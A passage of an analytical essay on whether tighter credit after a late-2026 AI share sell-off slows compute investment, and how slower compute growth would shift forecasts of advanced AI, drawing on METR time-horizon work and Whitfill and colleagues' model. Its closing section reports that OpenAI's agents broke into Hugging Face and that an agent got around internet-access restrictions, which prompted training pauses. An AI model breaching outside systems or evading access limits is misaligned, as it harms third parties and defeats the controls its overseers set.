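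The extra cost is trivial for the strongest companies. Hyperscalers had issued $279 billion of bonds in 2026, more than 2.5 times their total for 2025. If they borrowed that much again, an extra 18 basis points would add about $500 million a year to their interest bill, less than a thousandth of what the largest spenders plan to invest this year. The damage had not spread to other companies' debt either. The average spread for financially sound American companies was still below 80 basis points at the end of November, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Matt Brill manages bond funds at Invesco, which may own some of the debt he writes about.

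At the other extreme, CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded around 17.5%, and the company said it would avoid new unsecured borrowing at such rates through 2027. But it expected to pay only 7 to 7.5% on its next loan, which would be secured by Nvidia chips and cover over 90% of the related investment. Lenders had become reluctant to lend to CoreWeave without collateral, but would still finance chips they could seize.

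Expensive debt also does less harm to spending on chips than to spending on buildings and power supply. The yearly payment on a loan is:

payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Here r is the interest rate and n the number of years. If a company repays a loan for chips over four years, raising the rate from 7.25% to 17.5% increases the payment by 24%, because most of each payment repays the price of the chips. On a twenty-year loan for a building or a power plant, the same rise increases the payment by 89%. A long credit squeeze would therefore hinder the construction of sites for future chips more than the purchase of chips.

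### Spending plans and cash

Going into November, Amazon expected to spend $220 billion on capital investment in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion and SpaceX up to $88 billion, for a total of $828 billion. None of the five appears to have lowered its plans by 4 December. An NDTV Profit article on a report by the investment bank Jefferies gives an expected total of more than $1.04 trillion for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in 2027. That is about 40% more than the $740 billion those four plan for 2026, and UBS expects the same growth rate for AI capital investment as a whole.

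In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to raise capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). PYMNTS also surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July, before share prices fell, and none planned to reduce their AI budget.

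All five companies except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. Jefferies puts free cash flow at minus $35 billion for Amazon and minus $9 billion for Alphabet. PYMNTS, which counts Oracle instead of SpaceX, finds that its five companies invested $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations brought in. They had invested $105.8 billion a year earlier.

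The five companies' operations generated $198.6 billion in the quarter. If lenders and shareholders had refused to provide any more money, the companies would have had to invest roughly 14% less, which would still have been 88% more than a year earlier. The real cut would be deeper, because Amazon cannot spend Microsoft's surplus and companies also pay dividends out of this cash. Even so, most of their current spending does not depend on outside money.

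Further growth depends more on outside funding. Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. If they could raise no outside money in 2027, they would have to cut their planned spending by roughly $200 billion. For the four largest, that would lower expected spending from $1.04 trillion to $840 billion, about 14% above 2026. Brill's group of companies may differ slightly from these four, but losing all outside funding would apparently leave hyperscaler spending close to flat rather than halve it.

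### Compute in operation

In November 2026, companies were starting to use chips they had ordered months earlier, so the sell-off could hardly have affected installed compute yet. Epoch AI's estimate that capacity was growing 2.6x a year is also based mostly on chip sales from before the worst of the sell-off.

Suppliers were still reporting strong orders. The server maker Dell raised its annual revenue forecast for the third time in 2026, but its shares fell 7%. Nvidia's chief financial officer said the company's growth plans remained intact. Companies also kept signing new deals. On 1 December the data-centre company Hut 8 announced a $7.2 billion lease to a developer of frontier models.

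Data-centre construction was already running late before the sell-off. By mid-October, developers had delayed, withdrawn or failed to win approval for at least 47 large American projects, according to 정 (2026), *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, a Korean summary of *Financial Times* reporting. Goldman Sachs expects only about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 to open on time, and about 50% of that planned for 2028, according to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*. Developers mostly blame power, permits and local opposition, though banks now examine those risks more closely before they lend.

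The setbacks since the start of November have been delays and suspended financing, and no large project appears to have been cancelled. Late power lines pushed the opening of a Chicago data centre belonging to Edged Compute into 2028, and a rating agency downgraded its bonds. Because of the new American licence rules, banks paused billions of dollars of loans for data centres in South-east Asia that serve Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs* reports that the projects will probably continue. DayOne, a Singapore data-centre operator, put on hold its plan to raise up to $5 billion by selling shares and may try again in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore-based DayOne is said to pause US IPO plans*.

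### How falling prices reach the chips

A fall in the price of a share or bond takes no money from the company that issued it. Anthropic and new investors had already completed a record $107.3 billion share sale and private placement when the shares fell on their second day, so the shareholders bore that day's loss. Prices matter to a company when it next needs to raise money, so the effect on compute depends on which companies need money soon.

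The same is true of loans. About 20 banks had agreed to lend $18 billion for Project Jupiter, a 2.45 GW data-centre campus in New Mexico for Oracle. HSBC later sold about $300 million of that loan for around 85 cents on the dollar, according to The Straits Times' *HSBC offloads US$300m in troubled data centre loan at steep discount*. The project kept its funding because another lender took HSBC's place, but HSBC's loss will make banks more careful about lending to the next project.

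Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can pay for most of their investment from profits and can borrow the rest cheaply. Neoclouds and the owners of single projects need new debt for almost everything they build. If they fail, new owners can run their chips, as happened with the networks of bankrupt telecom companies. Some industry executives expect the number of neoclouds to shrink from hundreds to between seven and ten, according to 정.

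The AI labs are a more serious weak point. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, as much as its annualised revenue at the end of November, so it relies on investors to cover its other costs. It is now seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after earlier plans to raise at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), a German stock-market article, puts OpenAI's reported commitments to buy compute at about $750 billion, or 15 years of revenue at the current rate. About $300 billion of that is with Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build the data centres. Microsoft received about 11% of its revenue from OpenAI in the third quarter. If OpenAI paid less than it has promised, the hyperscalers would have less cash to invest, even if their own lenders remained confident.

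How much OpenAI and others could cut depends on their contracts, most of which are private. The known cases suggest commitments are firm only under certain conditions. At Project Jupiter, Oracle sent the developer a *force majeure* notice, which invokes a clause that excuses a party when events outside its control prevent it from performing. Oracle wanted to be able to postpone payments if the project ran into trouble, though it kept the planned opening date. Anthropic may be able to end its $45 billion contract with the British neocloud Nscale if Nscale cannot finance its West Virginia site or misses its delivery dates. A credit squeeze that delays a supplier could therefore allow its customer to cancel the order.

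A reader argued online to Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and its risks, that AI progress is unusually sensitive to investment. The reader said a crash could slow AI far more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because compute and algorithmic progress both depend on exponential growth in money and in the number of researchers. The reader contrasted this with the iPhone, as Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it. Todd replied that share prices could crash without much of a fall in investment, because hyperscalers' revenues do not depend much on the economic cycle. This has some precedent, since training compute kept growing when Nvidia's shares lost more than half their value in 2018 and again in 2022.

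These claims are compatible, because Todd's is about whether a crash reduces investment and the reader's is about what happens if it does. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot. He also said his argument had weakened since he first made it, because companies now pay for much more compute with debt and hyperscalers invest more relative to their revenue.

Todd added that past investment has already fixed much of the coming growth in compute, so a cut in investment might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then further advances might have attracted new money. This partly persuaded the reader, who now thought lower investment and slower progress were less likely to keep reinforcing each other. Two years is plausible for data centres, which take that long to build, but probably too long for the chips inside them, which account for much of the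 cost and which companies can order about six months ahead. A company that lost confidence in early 2027 could leave a finished building partly empty that same year.

### A fleet of chips

Compute is a stock and capex pays for additions to it. Suppose that a company has a fleet of 100 units of compute and adds 130 in a year. The fleet grows 2.3x, to 230. If the company adds another 130 the next year, the fleet reaches 360:

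growth = 1 + (units added ÷ fleet at the start of the year) = 1 + 130 ÷ 230 = 1.57

If the company halves its purchases to 65 units, the fleet still grows to 1.28 times its previous size. Growth slows sharply, but the fleet would shrink only if the company retired more units than it bought.

The same calculation can be applied to UBS's forecasts of AI capex, which are $1.4 trillion for 2027 and $1.5 trillion for 2028. It assumes that the 130 units are what $1.0 trillion of AI capex bought in 2026, and that companies retire no chips, start using new ones in the year they buy them and spend a constant share of capex on them. The first two columns of results assume that performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49x a year, and the last two assume no improvement, as would happen for buyers if shortages raised prices as fast as chips got better.

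| AI capex | 2027, better chips | 2028, better chips | 2027, no improvement | 2028, no improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS forecast | 2.2x | 1.9x | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| Flat at $1.0 trillion | 1.8x | 1.7x | 1.6x | 1.4x |
| Halved to $0.5 trillion | 1.4x | 1.4x | 1.3x | 1.2x |

The fleet's growth slows even if UBS's forecast is right. To keep the fleet growing 2.3x a year with better chips, companies would have to spend about $1.5 trillion in 2027 and $2.4 trillion in 2028. Extrapolating the growth of 2026 therefore means assuming much more spending than UBS, which is optimistic, expects. In the most pessimistic case with better chips, the fleet at the end of 2028 would be slightly smaller than UBS's forecast implies for the end of 2027, so halving the budget would set compute back by a little over a year by then.

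### Delays or an early end

UBS expects delays and mergers rather than a general collapse in spending. It raised its forecasts after the hyperscalers published their third-quarter results, citing mainly the demand for cloud computing. Google's cloud revenue grew 103% from a year earlier, Oracle's grew 62% and Microsoft's Azure revenue grew 48%, all faster than in the previous quarter, according to Asianet Newsable.

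Christopher Wood, a strategist at Jefferies, thinks the investment cycle could end much earlier than planned. He points to wider spreads even for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, negative free cash flow, and weaker growth in the businesses that pay for the investment. Growth in Alphabet's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and Amazon's online stores grew only 2%. Wood also estimates that AI capex provided about two thirds of American economic growth in the year to September. If so, cutting that spending would weaken the whole economy, including the advertising and retail sales that the hyperscalers rely on.

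The credit figures fit UBS's view better so far. A rise of 15 basis points for the four strongest hyperscalers is a very mild warning, and those companies do most of the spending. But UBS said it would reconsider if the labs' revenue growth slowed meaningfully, and if *The Wall Street Journal* is right, that has begun to happen at OpenAI, one of the two most important labs. The hyperscalers would still be paid if Anthropic is winning the customers that OpenAI is failing to add, but they might not be if demand for both labs is weakening.

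Analysts have previously predicted a slowdown too soon, which is another reason to doubt Wood's view. In September 2025, according to Mint, they expected hyperscalers to invest $433 billion in 2026 and assumed that growth would slow sharply from the end of 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone now plan to invest up to $740 billion, 71% more. In spring 2026 several banks expected AI capex to reach $1 trillion in 2027, but UBS now expects it to do so in 2026. UBS's own earlier forecasts for 2026 and 2027 were also too low, and it has since raised both.

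Those errors all come from a boom, so they are weak evidence of how well analysts would predict its end. The companies could also exceed expectations more easily in 2025, when they could still pay for most increases with their own cash. If UBS's forecast for 2027 were too low by the same 71%, AI capex would reach $2.4 trillion. Lenders and shareholders would have to provide most of the additional $1 trillion, which is about twice the total AI-related debt that companies issued in the first eleven months of 2026.

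## What slower compute growth does to predicted dates

If AI capex grows only 7% in 2028, as UBS expects, the world's stock of compute will keep growing, but more slowly than in 2026. How long that delays advanced AI depends largely on whether algorithmic progress slows too. Much of the yearly gain in effective compute will continue if researchers can find better methods without extra chips, but if they need ever more chips to test their ideas, slower compute growth will slow research as well as training.

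In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that research depends on chips and forecast the time horizon, a measure METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

In the method described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on most of its tasks and has each AI model attempt each task six times. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success at each task length. The model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result. The people METR times are new to the project, so someone who works on the project every day might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled every seven months,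 or grew 3.3x a year.

### Why horizons would follow compute

Whitfill and colleagues start from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. E is the compute researchers use for experiments, and k is a constant. A larger λ means extra experiments speed up research more. A larger β means the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster as methods get better.

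The argument then takes four steps. All growth rates in it are logarithmic, so half of 4x a year is 2x a year.

1. The horizon's growth rate is the growth rate of effective compute times an elasticity, e, which is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises 1%. That gives growth of Y = e × (growth of C + growth of A).
2. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. Otherwise the fraction in the second equation keeps changing. Steady progress therefore requires growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E.
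3. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a lab's research compute, C and E both grow at the same rate, g. Then growth of Y = e × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g.
4. The horizon and research compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so e must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving g halves the growth of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate e at 0.454 and take λ ÷ β to be about 0.95. Ten times the compute would make the horizon 2.8 times as long with fixed algorithms, and 7.7 times as long once the extra experiments have also improved the algorithms. About half of the effect of compute therefore comes through research.

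The equations leave out human researchers. Whitfill and colleagues add them, using an estimate that labour counts for about two thirds of research input at OpenAI. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6x a year, far more slowly than its compute. The calculation does not count AI agents as labour.

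### The check on Llama and Qwen

If e is constant, models built the same way with different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line when horizon and compute are both plotted on logarithmic scales. The slope should also be the same for families with different algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

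A single slope explained most of the variation within the groups compared, with an R² of 0.906 across 30 data points (1 would be a perfect fit). The horizon levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained small and large Llama models on the same text, so the ratio of parameters to text changed with size. Correcting for that ratio raised R² to 0.949, and a slightly curved line fitted better still, at 0.972.

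This is moderately good evidence that the horizon rises with training compute as a power law, at least over about four orders of magnitude. It doesn't test whether algorithmic progress slows when experiments slow, because algorithms were fixed within each family. About half of the predicted delay depends on that untested link.

### Dates under OpenAI's projected spending

Whitfill and colleagues applied their formula to an OpenAI spending projection that *The Information* reported in September 2025. Under that projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030.

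| Milestone | Delay compared with the past trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if the curve bends | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress happens after compute growth slows. If compute growth falls from 4x to 1.5x a year, progress that used to take one year takes 3.4 years. On the long-run trend, models reach 80% success on month-long tasks about a year after they reach 50%, according to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*. That gap grows to several years if it falls after the slowdown.

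Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, and OpenAI's plans have grown since. The projection was based on a reported $350 billion computing bill, less than half of what OpenAI had reportedly committed to by late 2026. The two totals may cover different years, and OpenAI may not be able to pay all that it has promised. It plans to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as it spent on cloud compute in 2025. No slowdown is visible yet, but the projected slowdown was not due to start this early.

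### The faster trend since 2024

Time horizons have grown faster than the forecast assumed, doubling about every four months (8x a year) since 2024. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* calculates that at this rate they would reach one month (167 working hours) by the end of 2027, compared with the end of 2029 on the long-run trend.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, underestimated the change. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she recounts predicting in January that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. By May, the longest horizon was at least 16 hours.

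OpenAI's compute grew too slowly to explain this speed-up under the model. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, OpenAI's research compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so horizon growth of 8x a year would need compute growth of about 8x a year. OpenAI's compute grew only about 4x in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows 3x a year.

So growth in horizons can change without a change in compute growth, perhaps because labs found a better way to train reasoning models. That weakens the forecasting model, but it does not show that progress would continue at the same pace if compute growth slowed, because compute growth at the leading labs has not slowed yet.

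The effect of slower compute growth on predicted dates depends on whether the forecaster uses the old relation between compute and horizons or the new one. If compute growth fell to 1.5x a year immediately, the horizon would double every 20 months under the old relation. Under the new one, in which horizons grow 8x a year when compute grows 4x, it would double every 14 months. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes 3.4 doublings, which would take 5.8 years under the old relation and 3.9 under the new. If nothing slowed, it would take a little over a year.

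The early progress also reduces the four-year delay for month-long tasks. Even if the horizon went back to doubling every seven months after May 2026, it would reach one month in spring 2028, about when the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then mainly delay longer tasks and higher success rates.

### The six-order example with a slowdown

In the earlier example, effective compute grows 12x a year and closes a gap of six orders of magnitude in 5.6 years. If AI budgets stop growing after year three, training compute then grows only as fast as chips improve, about 1.5x a year instead of 4x.

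By the end of year three, effective compute has risen 3.2 orders of magnitude, leaving 2.8 to go. If algorithms keep improving 3x a year, effective compute then grows 4.5x a year and closes the rest of the gap in 4.2 years. The predicted arrival moves from 5.6 years away to 7.2, or from mid-2032 to early 2034.

If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, algorithms improve only 1.4x a year. Effective compute then grows 2.1x a year, and arrival takes 11.8 years, until late 2038. Most of the possible delay therefore comes from the assumption that research depends on compute, the less certain part of the model.

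| Gap to the threshold | No slowdown | Algorithms keep their pace | Algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six orders | 5.6 years | 7.2 years | 11.8 years |
| Eight orders | 7.4 years | 10.3 years | 18.1 years |
| Effect of a hundredfold error | 1.9 years | 3.1 years | 6.3 years |

The slowdown also makes errors in the threshold shift the predicted date further. A threshold that is a hundred times too low makes the forecast 6.3 years too early in the slowest case, compared with 1.9 years without the slowdown.

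The predicted date also depends on when the slowdown starts. If budgets grew for one more year, the 11.8 years would fall to 9.3, because one year of fast growth replaces 3.4 years of slow growth.

### Sudden cuts in compute

A war or financial collapse could reduce the amount of compute as well as slow its growth. Under Whitfill and colleagues' steady-growth formula, a lab that lost 90% of its compute and then returned to growing its compute 4x a year would be delayed by about 1.7 years, the time it takes compute to grow tenfold at that rate.

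If compute stays at the lower level, the loss is much worse. Simulations from July 2026 used a modified version of the AI Futures Model to compare a lab whose compute is frozen with one whose compute is cut tenfold and then frozen. The cut applied equally to experiments, AI research agents and final training runs. The lab with less compute took about six times as long to move between milestones, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times, so progress that would take two years with frozen compute would take about twelve.

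The slowdown is smaller than tenfold because the lab keeps the models it has already trained and can continue improving its software. The rate of progress falls tenfold at first, then partly recovers. How much it recovers depends on how fast software is improving now and how much research depends on experiments. The modellers estimated the dependence on experiments by polling AI researchers, so the result adds little independent support for Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that experiments are the bottleneck.

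None of the spending forecasts made in autumn 2026 implies a cut of this size.

### By 2030 or much later

Some forecasters conclude that advanced AI will probably arrive by about 2030 or else much later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, and Benjamin Todd and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made similar arguments in 2025. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

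1. The chance of reaching the threshold in a given year depends on how many orders of magnitude of effective compute developers add that year.
2. Training compute is growing unusually fast because budgets are rising, training runs are getting longer and the leading labs are taking a larger share of the world's chips.
3. These sources of growth will be largely used up by around 2030.
4. Algorithmic progress will then slow as well, because it has depended on rapid growth in compute and in the number of researchers.
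5. Nobody knows where the threshold is, so each order of magnitude over a wide range is about equally likely to contain it.

If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next 12 orders of magnitude, the yearly chance of reaching it is the number of orders of magnitude crossed that year divided by 12. When compute and algorithms together give 12x growth a year, this chance is 9%. When compute growth falls to 1.5x a year, the chance falls to 5.4% if algorithms keep improving at the same pace, or to 2.6% if they slow in proportion.

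If the forecast starts in January 2027 and compute growth slows three years later, the chance of AGI arriving before 2030 is 27%. A forecaster who reached January 2030 without seeing AGI would have 8.8 orders of magnitude left to consider. The new median would be autumn 2036 if algorithmic progress kept its pace and late 2043 if it slowed in proportion to compute. "Much later" describes the second date well but exaggerates the first, so the argument needs algorithmic progress to slow along with compute.

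There is fairly good evidence that spending will reach a limit, but not for when it will do so. Epoch AI says that, with AI capex already so high, producing compute much faster would require "dramatic economic changes". But in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. It reached that conclusion in August, before credit became more expensive for the weaker data-centre builders. The longer lead times of very large projects could also slow growth before 2030.

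Spreading the probability evenly over 12 orders of magnitude expresses ignorance about where the threshold lies, and better evidence could change it. Someone who thinks today's models are close to automating research should put more of the probability in the next few orders of magnitude, which raises the chance of AGI before 2030 and makes the later fall steeper. Someone who thinks AGI needs a brain's worth of very long training examples should put less there.

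### AI that speeds up its own research

The most serious objection is that AI systems could take over enough of the research to keep algorithmic progress fast after compute slows. If that feedback became strong enough, progress could accelerate without any new chips, a scenario researchers call a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out in their main model by assuming that only experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. They say their forecast holds only until such a feedback loop begins.

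In late 2026 METR found signs that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. It spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch AI's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with a tentative estimate of about 80%, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

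In the example, if AI doubles the rate of algorithmic progress, from 3x to 9x a year, just as compute growth falls to 1.5x, arrival comes in 5.4 years, slightly earlier than with no slowdown. If a shortage of experiments had first cut algorithmic progress to 1.4x, doubling that rate would give only 1.9x a year and arrival in 9.1 years. If AI doubled the growth rate of total effective compute from the start, to 144x a year, the gap would close in 2.8 years, before the slowdown began.

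The size of the acceleration is uncertain. According to Lorica, estimates range from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4x when models from other labs are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster.

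The energy analyst and writer Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was partly catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's view of training compute if other inputs, such as experiments, data or staff, grew faster. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration.

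The acceleration looks smaller at OpenAI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of OpenAI's data, reports that the company's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, compared with Epoch AI's 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, although the two series may not be fully comparable.

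Some evidence supports the assumption that compute limits research. Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express, yet the company's models improved only about twice as fast. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews and is probably too high. But if it is roughly right, something other than labour is limiting research, and compute for experiments is a likely candidate.

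OpenAI asked its researchers about this trade-off more directly in *Research acceleration* (2026). The median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. If compute grows 4x a year, a 30% loss sets a team back about three months, so by this measure the agents are valuable but could make up for only a short pause in compute growth. The sample was 101 employees, and better agents would be worth more.

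The agents still fail often. Between March and October, their estimated success rate at OpenAI rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models. Naam calculates that the agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and that agents at Google reach it on tasks of nine minutes. Estimates based on the capability index imply horizons more than 30 times as long. Part of this gap is expected because OpenAI's researchers know their projects well and METR's testers do not, but METR estimates that effect at no more than about tenfold.

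METR has begun to test work that is harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on an updated set of evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the tasks required judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Choosing which experiments to run also requires judgement, and that choice matters more when compute is scarce.

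Still, the objection deserves considerable weight. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident of this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. That assumes the trend carries over to tasks where agents are still weak. But even slower progress could reach an important threshold before 2028, too early for a compute slowdown to delay it. Similarly, the median forecast in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* is that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028, shortly before compute limits might begin to matter.

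### Compute spent on using models

Another objection is that labs can improve results by using more compute when running a model. A reasoning model can work on a problem for longer, and many agents can try different approaches at once. Whitfill and colleagues count the compute for training and experiments but leave out the compute for running models in these ways.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6x. The remaining factor of about 1.8x came from using the hardware more efficiently. If that gain continued while compute capacity grew only 1.5x a year, the capacity to run agents would still grow about 2.7x a year.

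More of this capacity could extend what existing models can do, especially on problems where a program can pick out the best attempt. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the supply of tokens was growing 3x to 4x a year while demand was growing about 10x. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest users used ten times as much as the median. Agents also run on chips that a lab could otherwise use for training. Using more compute to run models can therefore soften a slowdown, but it is unlikely to fully offset one for long if chips are scarce.

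### New methods

A new method could also lower the threshold or speed up progress at any time. Reasoning models may be a recent example. Such discoveries weaken the link between the yearly chance of AGI and the yearly growth of compute.

In the 12-order example, suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that someone discovers a method that works with the compute already available. The total yearly chance then falls from about 11% to 4.6% after the slowdown, instead of from 9% to 2.6%. The fall is still large, but the chance in later years is higher than it would be without such a discovery being possible.

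How much this helps depends again on experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable algorithmic improvements had helped mainly in large training runs. If the next method is similar, researchers may need a lot of compute to notice that it works.

### What published forecasts assume about a slowdown

*AI 2027* relied partly on a direct extrapolation of METR's time horizons. Its forecasters gave about 40% weight to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. The forecasters then adjusted the result by judgement to allow for economic and political obstacles. The curve has no term for compute, so a change in spending plans affects the predicted date only through that adjustment.

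The later AI Futures Model includes the compute used for experiments and for training, so slower compute growth produces a later date. Because the model also includes AI's contribution to research, the delay depends on whether the slowdown comes before or after that contribution becomes large. A forecaster can enter a lower growth rate and see how the date changes, which is clearly better than adjusting the date by hand.

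The Forecasting Research Institute instead surveys experts and superforecasters. In its June 2026 results, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 if it arrives this century, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mostly not physical. Each forecaster's answer already includes whatever slowdown that person expects, so adding a delay for slower compute to the median would count some of that slowdown twice.

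### Pauses in training

Labs can also slow their own progress while their compute keeps growing. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models when an agent got around restrictions on internet access. Anthropic stopped some riskier training for several weeks, and on 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

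None of these pauses shows up in chip counts or capex, because the labs still had their data centres and could use much of the idle compute to serve customers or study safety. An estimate of training compute based on the number of chips a lab owns would therefore be too high for those months.

A short pause delays a training run by no more than the length of the pause. A lasting change in how labs use their chips would matter more. If a lab permanently halved the share of its compute used for its largest run, and its total compute kept growing 4x a year, its largest runs would stay six months behind the earlier trend.
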